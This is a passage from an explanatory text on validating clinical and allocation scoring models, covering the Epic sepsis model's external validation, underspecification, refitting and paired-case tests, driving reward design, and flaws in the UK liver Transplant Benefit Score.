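Epic tested its sepsis model at three sites and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then ran the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients and measured an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the hospitalizations. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

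Epic disputed the study, and part of the gap came from the choice of outcome. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Later tests still agreed with the low figure on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65 (95 percent interval, 0.61 to 0.70). Chance did not account for 99.7 percent of the variation between the results, so no single AUC describes the model everywhere.

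The first version was a penalised logistic regression, and so a weighted sum. In 2022 Epic replaced it with an ensemble of decision trees that each health system can fine-tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To check for the antibiotics problem, they also excluded each patient's scores after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version in August 2025.

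All four systems had fine-tuned the model on their own earlier patients, so the study tested it on later patients from the same systems and doesn't show how it would perform at a hospital that installs it untuned. The researchers also had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30.1 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a cut-off that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases there catches only about 42 percent of all sepsis cases.

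In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospitalizations in three hospitals around Boston. The model ran silently, so its alerts couldn't affect treatment. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted each hospitalization once, 0.62 when they counted each hour's prediction, and 0.53 when they also muted alerts for eight hours after each alarm, as hospitals often do.

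The highest figure comes from an uneven comparison. For a patient with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excludes any earlier false alarm. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, leaving little time for a false alarm. The hourly figure avoids this problem, though it depends on the length of the time windows. A hospital that uses the model to put patients on a watch list may care most about results per stay, while one that pages a doctor at each alert needs results per alert. In the invented organ example, the unit should be one offer with all the patients who could have received it.

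### What each measure misses

*Agreement on pairs* is the share of pairs that the function puts in the same order as the panel or the outcomes. The AUC is a special case, in which each pair has one patient with the outcome and one without. Unstable judgements limit the agreement that any function can reach, and easy pairs raise the measured agreement. The measure also counts all mistakes equally, whether they shorten a patient's life by a month or by ten years.

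*Rank correlation* compares whole rankings. Kendall's tau, for instance, gives the bottom of the list as much importance as the top. If a function swaps the first two of 100 candidates, a different patient receives the organ, but tau falls only from 1 to 0.9996 because the swap reverses one pair in 4,950.

*Calibration* is the match between predicted and observed frequencies. About 20 percent of the patients to whom a model gives a 20 percent risk should have the outcome. Likewise, when a logit model gives a probability of 0.7 that people will favour one patient in a pair, they should pick that patient 70 percent of the time. Checking agreement on pairs doesn't reveal poor calibration, because doubling every score leaves the order the same. Calibration matters wherever a system uses a cut-off. The four health systems needed cut-offs of 14, 29, 35 and 37 to catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases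 they tested, so a hospital that borrowed another's cut-off could miss many more patients than it expected. Good calibration isn't enough on its own either, because a model that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated but can't rank anybody.

*The harm from wrong decisions* is a measure that weights each kind of error by how much harm it does. In the Boston hospitals, a cut-off of 25 flagged 62 percent of hospitalizations with sepsis and 12.4 percent of the others. In 1,000 hospitalizations with 33 cases of sepsis, that means about 20 cases caught, 13 missed and 120 false alarms. If a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms, the total harm equals about 371 false alarms, compared with 660 without the model. If a missed case is only as bad as five, the total is about 183, compared with 165 without the model, so the hospital would do better without it. The AUC is 0.86 in both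 cases. The calculation also favours the model, because it assumes that doctors would have missed every case without an alert. The measure's weakness is that someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case, which is a value judgement much like the weights themselves.

*Results by subgroup* can differ sharply from the overall figure. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.75 among patients over 69, against 0.86 for all patients. The overall figure is higher partly because it includes easy comparisons between old patients with sepsis and young ones without it. The same cut-off caught only 35 percent of sepsis cases in patients under 34, but raised a false alarm for 32 percent of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. Results were nearly the same for men and women.

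Separate AUCs for each group can't reveal a penalty applied equally to everyone in one group, because each AUC is based only on comparisons within a group. If a function took 0.1 off the score of every patient in one group, no group's AUC would change. To find such a penalty, the tester should compare the outcomes of patients from different groups who have equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the cost algorithm.

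### Sample size and reporting

Agreement p on n independent pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To measure an agreement of 85 percent to within 3 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, the hospital needs about 544 pairs. However, a model that predicts some of a person's answers well tends to predict her other answers well too, so the answers aren't independent. If each person judges m pairs and the model's successes have a correlation of ρ within a person, the hospital needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many answers. With 60 pairs each and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 3.95, so the hospital needs about 2,150 answers from 36 people.

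For predicted risks, the number of cases with the rarer outcome is what counts. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without it. The logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected cases has a standard error of roughly

√((1 − φ) / (nφ))

where φ is the share of cases with the outcome. At the Boston rate of 3.3 percent, measuring the ratio to within a factor of 1.2 takes about 112 cases of sepsis, or 3,400 hospitalizations. Each subgroup needs similar numbers. There were only 54 sepsis cases among patients under 34, and the interval for their AUC ran from 0.82 to 0.92, five times as wide as the one for all patients. Showing that a rare failure stays below a required rate can take far more cases.

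Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, give a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models. For a weight function, the most important items are:

- the source and dates of the data, and how the training and test cases differ
- the definition of the outcome and of each predictor
- the reasons for the sample size, and the treatment of missing data
- the full model, in a form that lets others compute its predictions
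- performance with confidence intervals, including results for key subgroups and variation between sites
- any steps to address fairness, and access to the data and code.

Wong, Currey and colleagues followed the checklist, but nobody outside Epic can publish the formula of its proprietary model. TRIPOD+AI also covers only reporting, so a complete report on a poor model satisfies it.

### Why a good score does not settle the weights

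Suppose that in every pair of patients in the hospital's data, one patient leads by the same amount d in both urgency and benefit, and the waiting times differ by t. The difference between their scores is

w₁d + w₂d + w₃t = (w₁ + w₂)d + w₃t

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of urgency, benefit and waiting time. Only the sum of the first two weights affects the result. The weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) both have a sum of 0.8, so they rank every such pair identically and, in a logit model, give it the same probability. They will get the same marks on every measure above, however many pairs of this kind the hospital holds out. But P and Q are not a pair of this kind, since P leads in urgency and Q in benefit. The first set gives the organ to Q, as before, while the second gives it to P, by 0.63 to 0.50.

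With the waiting-time weight at 0.2 and the sum at 0.8, P wins whenever the urgency weight exceeds about 0.514. Any urgency weight from 0 to 0.8 fits the data. This is *underspecification*, in which many weightings fit the data equally well but decide other cases differently.

Real criteria are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation still makes their weights hard to estimate separately. In a linear regression on two criteria with equal spread and correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated difference between their weights is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the variance of their estimated sum. At ρ = 0.95 this ratio is 39, so the standard error of the difference is more than six times that of the sum. More data with the same correlation reduce both errors but leave their ratio unchanged.

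D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem on real data in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. One experiment used *polygenic scores*, weighted sums of genetic variants that predict a trait. Many variants nearly always occur together, so analysts group them and keep one from each group, though there is little in the data to favour one choice over another. The researchers made 1,000 different selections and fitted a score for eye pressure to each, using mostly British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database. The scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. A score's performance on the British group hardly predicted its performance on the non-British group (rank correlation 0.135), so picking the score with the best held-out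 result would have been little better than picking one at random for the new population.

They found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two classifiers with almost the same accuracy disagreed on 16 percent of even the ordinary images.

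In another experiment, the researchers trained 15 models to predict kidney injury in hospital patients, all with similar held-out scores. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant. Both inputs reflect hospital routine more than kidney health. In two models that differed only in their random seed, the changes moved many patients across the decision threshold, but mostly different patients in each model.

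Their evidence varies in strength. The accuracy of ten skin-disease models seemed to vary more for some skin types than overall, but the researchers found that chance could easily explain this for three of the four types they tested. The p-value for the fourth was 0.03, which is weak evidence after four tests, and they call these results exploratory. The image classifiers are also long out of date. The polygenic scores are the most relevant evidence because they are plain weighted sums, and correlated criteria cause the same problem in any weighted sum.

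### What constraints cost in accuracy

When the data don't determine the weights, expert knowledge can narrow the options. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes predictions worse. They used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer, with a random 80/20 split, to predict survival ten years after treatment from 23 features. Their model, an ensemble of decision trees, sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced cancer stage when all other features were the same. After surveying five clinicians and then talking with a clinical colleague, the researchers identified nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival. They then refitted the model with those nine constraints.

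The constraints did not measurably reduce accuracy. With all 68,345 training patients, the constrained and original models both had an AUC of 0.77. The researchers repeated the comparison on 300 random training sets at each of 18 sizes between 100 and 8,000 patients. The constrained model did better with 100 or 200 patients, and above that the two performed alike. When the researchers reversed the constraints, so that a higher age or stage could never lower predicted survival, accuracy fell at every size. Held-out accuracy could therefore detect nine constraints in the wrong direction, but not the local reversals in the original model.

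The researchers also measured the *ranking distance*, the share of pairs with different outcomes that two models put in a different order. The distance between the constrained and unconstrained models fell as the training sets grew, then levelled off above zero, so the models still ranked some pairs of patients differently even though they performed equally well overall. The researchers acknowledge that some of the distance may be chance variation between fits. The study also covers only one disease, and a random split of patients diagnosed in 2004 and 2005 can't show how either model would perform today.

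Constraints of this type would not decide between P and Q, because both sets of weights already satisfy them. Under either set, more urgency, benefit or waiting time always raises the score. The hospital would need a limit on the trade-off rate. If its committee ruled that a unit of urgency may never count for more than three units of benefit, the rule would exclude the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), whose rate is 7, but would still allow rates of both 1.67 and 2.04.

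### Refitting the weights

To find out how far the data determine the weights, the team refits them many times and compares the results.

1. Before starting, define "equally good", for example as a loss on the validation cases within one standard error of the best model's. Choose a fixed list of cases that resembles future decisions and includes close ones.
2. Refit with new random seeds, if the method uses any. An ordinary logit model has a single best fit as long as the criteria aren't redundant, so its weights don't depend on the seed.
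3. Refit on *bootstrap samples*. Draw people or hospitals at random from the training data, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Repeat every step of the fitting, including the choice of criteria, 1,000 times if the cost allows.
4. Refit plausible variants of the model, such as a logarithmic scale for waiting time, a threshold in place of a straight line, or a different penalty on large weights. Discard those that aren't equally good.
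5. Record the trade-off rates and the decisions on the fixed list for every fit.

New seeds alone aren't enough. D'Amour and colleagues warn that their own experiments, most of which changed only the seed, underestimate the problem.

The middle 95 percent of the bootstrap rates gives an interval for each trade-off rate. The team should use percentiles instead of a mean and standard deviation, because a rate grows without limit as the weight in its denominator approaches zero. The team should list the variants separately, since they aren't random draws. If the weights depend on the case, the team needs an interval for each of several typical patients.

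Suppose the hospital's bootstrap rates between urgency and benefit centre on 1.67, with 95 percent of them between 1.34 and 2.07, while the rate between waiting time and benefit stays at two thirds. The interval contains 1.78, the rate above which the organ goes to P instead of Q. If the logarithms of the rates follow a normal distribution, the organ goes to P in about 28 percent of the refits.

The *decision-flip rate* summarises such changes over all N cases on the list and all M refits:

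F = (1 / MN) · Σₘ Σᵢ [dₘ(i) ≠ d₀(i)]

Here d₀(i) is the decision of the model the hospital plans to use, dₘ(i) is the decision of refit m, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Two decisions differ only if they give the organ to different patients, so swaps lower down the list do not count. Because the flip rate is an average, the team should also report how the flips are distributed across decisions. A rate of 2.8 percent could mean that every decision is slightly uncertain, or that 90 percent of decisions never change and the other 10 percent are as doubtful as the choice between P and Q.

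A narrow interval can be misleading if the fitting method penalizes large weights. In the example where urgency and benefit always differ equally, a small penalty on the squared weights would split the sum of 0.8 into 0.4 for each. Every bootstrap refit would do nearly the same, so the rate would appear to be almost exactly 1, although the data contain no information about it. To detect this, the analyst can fix the rate at a series of values, say from 0.5 to 8, refit the other weights each time and plot the loss. A flat curve means that the data don't determine the rate.

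In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) apply a similar idea to neural networks, whose weights have no names. Different random seeds don't always produce very different models, so they train several models together and penalize any two that respond to the same changes in the input. On a task of answering questions about pictures, three such models gave the same answers to most of the training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the image. They conclude that, without further assumptions, accuracy on familiar data can't show which model will work on unfamiliar data.

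Refitting can't reveal a mistake that all the data share. Every refit to the pneumonia records, for example, would make asthma look protective, and the flip rate would be close to zero.

### When equally good models disagree

The hospital should decide how to handle contested cases before one arrives. If there is time, it should collect judgements that distinguish between the models. Suppose one patient leads by 0.2 in urgency, another leads by 0.5 in benefit, and they have waited equally long. With weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) on urgency, benefit and waiting time, the second patient ranks higher, because the benefit lead adds 0.15 and the urgency lead adds only 0.10. With weights of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the first patient ranks higher, because the urgency lead adds 0.14 and the benefit lead adds only 0.05. A few dozen judgements on pairs like this would reveal more about the trade-off rate between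 urgency and benefit than thousands on pairs in which the same patient leads on both.

Averaging the models doesn't add information. The average of those two sets is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). With those weights, P gets the organ by 0.60 to 0.54, but the original data support them no better than either set alone. D'Amour and colleagues make the same point about neural networks, arguing that if some of the equally good models do badly on new cases, averaging them all may be worse than choosing one carefully. Averaging makes more sense after the team has removed the models that break a known requirement.

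Referring contested cases to experts works only if the experts can tell which model's prediction is better. Vallon and colleagues showed six clinicians the main reasons behind the constrained and unconstrained models' predictions for 216 patients and asked which prediction was better. The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7 percent of the time, no more often than chance, even though it followed rules that other clinicians had endorsed. They chose it more often when the two models' reasons differed more. The experiment was small, with models trained on only 400 patients and one clinician reviewing each case, but it suggests that expert review may not resolve subtle disagreements between models.

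The hospital can't wait for new data before allocating an organ, so it also needs a rule for deciding the same day. It could treat two patients as tied if fewer than 90 percent of refits rank the same patient higher, then give the organ to whoever has waited longer, in this case Q. But waiting time already counts in the score, so this rule would count it twice. The hospital could instead draw lots. This would disregard the 72 percent of refits that rank Q higher, but that percentage isn't the probability that Q has the better claim, because it reflects only the variation between samples and not errors they all share. Drawing lots also spreads the harm of a mistaken weight, whereas if the hospital always follows a single model whose weight on urgency is slightly too low, patients like P will lose every close decision.

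## Testing consistency across scenarios with paired cases

The hospital's records may contain few pairs like P and Q, but the hospital can invent as many as it needs. A *paired-case test* scores two cases that differ in only one respect and compares the results. The test requires a prior decision about how that difference should affect the score, but it doesn't require recorded outcomes. It can therefore reveal a fault shared by all the recorded cases, which refitting can't expose.

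### Writing down what may change the weights

Weights that vary with the case are inconsistent only if they vary for an irrelevant reason. A committee might have good reason to give urgency less weight in patients so ill that they seldom survive the operation, but not in patients whose form was filled in by a different hospital. The committee should write down which reasons count as relevant before anyone runs a test, because people who see the results first can find a medical reason for almost any pattern.

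For the invented score, the rules might look like this:

| Feature of the case | Effect on the score | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A higher value never lowers it | Above 0.8, some weight may move from urgency to benefit |
| Expected benefit | A higher value always raises it | None |
| Waiting time | A higher value always raises it | None |
| Age | Only through urgency and benefit | None |
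| Hospital, units of measurement, order of the list | None | None |
| Other patients on the list | None | None |

A sensitive attribute is sometimes relevant. MELD 3.0 corrects MELD-Na's underestimate of women's risk, but it would have failed a test that required sex to make no difference, and MELD-Na would have passed.

### Invariance tests

An *invariance test* changes a detail that should not affect the decision. The function passes if the weights and the score stay the same, apart from rounding. Suppose waiting time is scaled so that 1 means ten years, and the rules count it from referral. Q was referred three years ago, so Q's waiting time is 0.3 and Q's score is 0.58. If Q's hospital counts from registration instead, seven months after referral, the waiting time falls to 0.242 and the score to 0.568. P, who scores 0.57, then gets the organ because Q's hospital counts from a different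 date.

The tester should compare the weights as well as the scores, because changes in several weights can cancel out in a score. Suppose the function uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for records from one hospital and 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23 for records from another. P scores 0.57 under both sets, so a tester who tried only P would miss the change, even though Q's score falls from 0.58 to 0.546. Comparing only the final decisions would catch even less, because most pairs aren't close enough for a small shift in the scores to change the decision.

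Some normally irrelevant features have a legitimate use. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, uses the registration number to break ties between patients whose scores match to five decimal places (*Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation*, 2025). An invariance test of that system should allow the number to affect the result only in a tie.

### Directional tests and sweeps

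A *directional test* changes a relevant input and checks that the score moves in the right direction. The function passes if no tested change moves the score in the wrong direction. MELD 3.0 would fail for sodium when bilirubin is very high, because lower sodium, which should raise the score, then reduces it.

Suppose the hospital uses the exception in its rules and switches from weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 once urgency exceeds 0.8. P, with an urgency of exactly 0.8, scores 0.57. If P's urgency rises to 0.85, the score falls to 0.34 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.56, so P drops further behind Q despite being sicker. Under the original weights, the score would have risen to 0.595, enough for P to receive the organ.

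A single pair can miss a drop in the score. P's score rises correctly from 0.52 at an urgency of 0.7 to 0.58 at 0.9. To find the drop between them, the tester needs a *sweep*, which moves one criterion through its whole range in small steps while the others stay fixed. In a sweep of urgency, P's score climbs steadily to 0.57, drops to 0.54 just past an urgency of 0.8, and doesn't return to 0.57 until urgency reaches 0.875. To pass, the curve must never fall, never jump by more than an agreed amount between neighbouring steps, and stay flat only where the rules allow it.

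The hospital can fix the score by applying the lower weight only to the part of urgency above 0.8 and keeping the weight on benefit unchanged. At an urgency of 0.85, P would then score 0.40 + 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.59 and win.

Sweeps should start from several different patients, because the curve may differ between patients with high and low benefit. Sweeps can also produce impossible patients, such as one with severe liver failure and perfect blood results. A clinician should remove these cases, since a strange score for a patient who can't exist does no harm.

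### Limits on the trade-off rate

A score can always move in the right direction and still trade one criterion for another at an unacceptable rate. Suppose the committee adds a lower limit to its existing upper limit, so that one unit of urgency must count for between one and three units of benefit. The function passes if the rate stays within those limits for every patient on a test list.

If the weights depend on the case, dividing one by the other no longer gives the rate. The tester has to divide the effects on the score:

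rate = (∂S/∂v₁) / (∂S/∂v₂), where ∂S/∂v₁ = w₁ + Σᵢ vᵢ · ∂wᵢ/∂v₁

The extra sum appears because a change in urgency also changes the weights. Suppose the weight on urgency is 0.6 − 0.2v₁, the weight on benefit is 0.2 + 0.2v₁, and the weight on waiting time stays at 0.2. For Q, with an urgency of 0.5, the weights are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the ratio of the first two is 1.67. But raising Q's urgency also shifts weight onto benefit, where Q scores high, so the true rate is 0.58/0.3 ≈ 1.93. A tester without the formula can find the same figure by lowering urgency slightly and searching for the benefit that restores the score.

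Committees will find it easier to set limits in real units. If an urgency of 1 means certain death within three months, and a benefit of 1 means ten extra years of life, then a rate of 1.67 makes ten percentage points of death risk worth 20 months of life, and a rate of 2.04 makes them worth about 24 months.

### The crash risk in driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies similar checks to reward functions, the formulas that score a car's behaviour while an algorithm learns to drive. It reviews 19 publications and examines ten in detail. Researchers wrote these functions by hand, but the checks work equally well on learned ones.

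The first pair compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Everyone should prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both scores, and seven of those nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

They then added a successful trip and asked how likely success must be before driving scores as well as staying parked. If G is the total score of a trip, the probability of success p at this *indifference point* satisfies

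G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −90. Driving and staying parked then score equally when the probability of a successful trip, p, is 0.9, so driving scores higher on average as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance per collision by multiplying the length of a trip by p/(1 − p) + 0.5, where 0.5 is the fraction of the final trip covered before the crash. For 10-kilometre trips, the break-even rate is one collision every 95 kilometres. Lowering it to one per million kilometres would require a crash score of about −1,000,000.

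Even the strictest of the nine published functions favoured driving over staying parked at a crash rate 2,000 times that estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine functions came from a racing video game, to which real safety standards don't apply. But errors in the estimate would have to be enormous to close a gap of that size.

A heavy crash penalty may teach a system that is just learning to drive never to move. Knox and colleagues say the developer can avoid this by starting from a competent driving policy, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward function then still reflects an acceptable risk.

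Their other checks also apply to weight functions. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as its results. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. A tester should also look for outcomes that the function omits or counts twice. For example, an organ score might count journey length twice by adding points for a short journey when its survival estimate already includes the damage from a long one.

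Knox and colleagues suggest using the reward function to score a trained system's bad behaviour alongside a version changed just enough to remove the fault. If the bad version scores higher, the reward function probably encourages the fault. They also warn against adjusting the reward until the trained system looks good, since a reward tuned this way may fit only the algorithm and conditions of the trial. All eight groups who described their design process had tuned their rewards this way.

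### Cycles and added options

A cycle occurs when a system ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. A function that gives each case its own score can't produce a cycle, because numbers have a fixed order. But a system that compares cases two at a time can, and so can a human panel.

With the second set of fitted weights, 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, P beats Q by 0.593 to 0.572. Staff might consider urgency ratings too imprecise to separate patients who differ by 0.2 or less, and compare such patients only on benefit and waiting time. A third patient, R, has an urgency of 0.65, a benefit of 0.7 and a waiting time of 0.2. Under this rule, R would beat P by 0.225 to 0.153, and Q would beat R by 0.297 to 0.225. P would still beat Q, because their urgencies differ by 0.3 and the full score applies. If staff compared two of the patients and then compared the winner with the third, the third patient would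 always get the organ.

With N cases and no ties, the tester can count the cycles from the number of comparisons kᵢ that each case wins:

cycles = N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 − Σᵢ kᵢ(kᵢ − 1)/2

P, Q and R win one comparison each, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 cycle. An automated system should have no cycles. A panel will have some through inconsistency alone, and the natural baseline is coin-tossing, which makes a quarter of all triples cyclic on average.

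*Adding an irrelevant option* tests for a different fault. If a new patient who can't win joins the list, the order of the others should stay the same. Suppose the hospital rescales waiting time so that the longest wait on the current list always equals 1. With only P and Q on the list, Q's three years become 1 and P's one year becomes 0.333. Under the second set of weights, Q wins by 0.698 to 0.635. Now T joins, with an urgency of 0.1, a benefit of 0.2 and a wait of ten years. T's wait becomes 1, which returns Q's to 0.3 and P's to 0.1, as on the original scale. T comes last with 0.289, but the organ now goes to P instead of Q, by 0.593 to 0.572.

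Setting the scales in advance removes this fault. To look for other faults, the tester can take real waiting lists, remove one losing patient at a time and check that the same patient still wins. If the rules reserve some organs for a particular group, the tester should run the check within each group.

### Replacing many questions with a few

*Value alignment verification* is a way of choosing the smallest set of such questions that guarantees a result. Brown and colleagues compare it to a driving test, which tests a driver on a few well-chosen tasks instead of on every road they might drive.

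Suppose the committee requires case a to rank above case b. For a weighted sum, this means

w · (a − b) > 0

where w is the list of weights, a and b are lists of criterion values, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the committee decides that Q should rank above P, the difference is (−0.3, 0.4, 0.2) and the condition becomes

−0.3w₁ + 0.4w₂ + 0.2w₃ > 0

The weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give 0.01 and pass. The weights (0.55, 0.27, 0.18) give −0.021 and the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) give −0.13, so both fail. Each requirement divides the space of possible weights in two with a flat boundary, and acceptable weights must lie on the right side of every boundary.

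Many requirements are redundant. Suppose the committee judges six pairs of patients with equal waiting times, and its answers imply that the rate between urgency and benefit is above 0.5, above 1, above 1.5, below 2.5, below 3 and below 4. Any function that satisfies the third and fourth conditions satisfies the rest, so the other four questions are redundant. With more criteria, a computer can find the redundant questions by linear programming. It takes one condition at a time and searches for weights that violate it but satisfy all the others. If none exist, the tester can drop that question.

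In a simple grid world with a goal and some water to avoid, two questions were enough to verify any agent that met the theorem's assumptions. In a driving simulation with a simulated judge, one test classified every reward function correctly with six questions chosen from 100. A pilot with real people's judgements was only 72 percent accurate.

An agent that passes the test will choose only options that are best by the tester's values, provided three assumptions hold. The tester's values and the function under test must both be weighted sums of the same known criteria. The agent must be *rational*, meaning that it always chooses an option with the highest value under its own weights. The questions must cover every distinction between best and inferior options that the tester cares about.

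Without them, the guarantee fails in different ways:

- *Ties.* If the test required only w · (a − b) ≥ 0, a function with all weights at zero would pass every question and could then choose anything. The weights (4/7, 3/7, 0) would pass the question about P and Q with a score difference of exactly zero, leaving the organ to the tie-break.
- *A hidden criterion.* Suppose the function adds 0.05 for patients who live in the hospital's own city. It will pass every question in which both patients live there, then rank a local P above an out-of-town Q by 0.62 to 0.58.
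- *Weights that change.* The score that switched weights at an urgency of 0.8 has a rate of 1.67 below that point and 1 above it. If the two questions use only patients below 0.8, the score passes them, although its rate later falls outside the required range of 1.5 to 2.5.
- *Random behaviour.* An agent that answers each question correctly 99 percent of the time has a 61 percent chance of passing 50 questions. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can verify exactly an agent about which the tester assumes nothing.
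- *Unsteady judges.* A wrong answer from the committee, which is most likely on a close pair, can exclude the right weights.

The hospital's score is deterministic, so random behaviour isn't a concern. The hospital should use the short test to check the trade-offs, and invariance tests and sweeps to find hidden criteria and changing weights.

### The UK Transplant Benefit Score

The UK liver score shows what such tests could have caught. Since March 2018, the *Transplant Benefit Score* has ranked most adults waiting for a non-emergency transplant when a liver becomes available from a donor whose brain has died. It is the difference between two predictions:

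benefit = survival with this liver − survival without a transplant

Each prediction is an expected number of days alive within the next five years, so neither can exceed about 1,826. A day counts the same in both, so the trade-off between them is fixed at one to one. The learned weights are in the survival regressions that produce the predictions, which are fitted to registry data. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the current version uses 16 characteristics of the patient and six of the donor. Four of the patient characteristics, including the size and number of tumours, apply only to people with liver cancer.

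### Cancer that appeared to prolong life

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) ran what amounts to a directional test. They simulated patients with chronic liver disease, added cancer and recalculated the score. Predicted survival without a transplant rose, with a median relative effect of 2.08 for a small tumour, 1.49 for a large one and 2.07 for several. Since the score subtracts this prediction, a patient who developed cancer became less likely to receive an offer.

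Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer. No single coefficient represents the effect of cancer, and each model can look sensible by itself, so reading the coefficients would not have revealed the problem. The absurdity appears only when both models score the same patient. The researchers suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other respects.

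The result resembles the protective weight that the pneumonia model gave asthma, and it raises the same difficulty. A regression describes the patients whom doctors put on the list. If doctors list people with cancer while their livers still work fairly well, those people may survive longer than others with similar blood results. According to a reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and others made a similar defence in *The Lancet*, writing that young cancer patients have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. On this view, the prediction could be right for typical cancer patients even though a new tumour never helps anyone.

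Waiting-list outcomes count against that defence, but not decisively. During the scheme's first three years, excluding the pandemic suspension, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they died or deteriorated (95 percent interval, 1.22 to 2.06). But patients who get few offers have more time to deteriorate, so the low scores may have caused part of the excess. Comparing cancer patients' predicted and observed survival up to transplant would test the prediction more directly.

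NHS Blood and Transplant updated the model's estimates on 4 October 2022, five months before Attia and colleagues published their letter. Narayanan and colleagues describe the update as a correction of the bias against cancer patients. In a joint statement in April 2025, published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations were still asking whether it had worked. Scoring the same simulated patients with and without a tumour, under both the old and new estimates, would show whether the reversal has gone. It would not show whether cancer patients now receive a fair share of livers.

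### Why older patients scored higher

In 2024, researchers published an analysis of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh assessed between 2002 and 2023. They combined the patients' ages and blood results with synthetic values for the other inputs and calculated a score for each patient. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had very different scores, although their disease was equally severe, with a median of 56 in both groups on UKELD, the UK's measure of severity.

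| Median prediction, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Benefit score | 1,317 | 706 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the middle row, where the gap is 598 days, compared with 26 in the first. (The columns don't subtract exactly because each figure is a separate median.) The gap in the first row is small because of the five-year limit. A young patient who will live for 40 years after a transplant and an older one who will live for eight can both be credited with at most five. Since credited survival with a transplant is nearly the same for everyone, the ranking depends on who would die soonest without one.

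Suppose a 30-year-old patient would live three years without a liver transplant and 25 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without and ten with. The younger patient gains 22 years and the older gains nine. If only the first five years of survival count, the gains shrink to two years for the younger patient and four for the older, so the older patient gets the liver. The order is the same with a ten-year limit, where the gains are seven and nine. The younger patient comes first only if the limit exceeds 12 years.

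The limit explains only part of the effect, because it can't explain why the model predicts that older patients will die so much sooner without a transplant than younger patients with equally severe disease. That prediction may be true, or it may reflect biases in the waiting-list records, a possibility the researchers raise. Paired cases can measure how strongly age affects the prediction, but checking whether the prediction is right requires data on patient outcomes.

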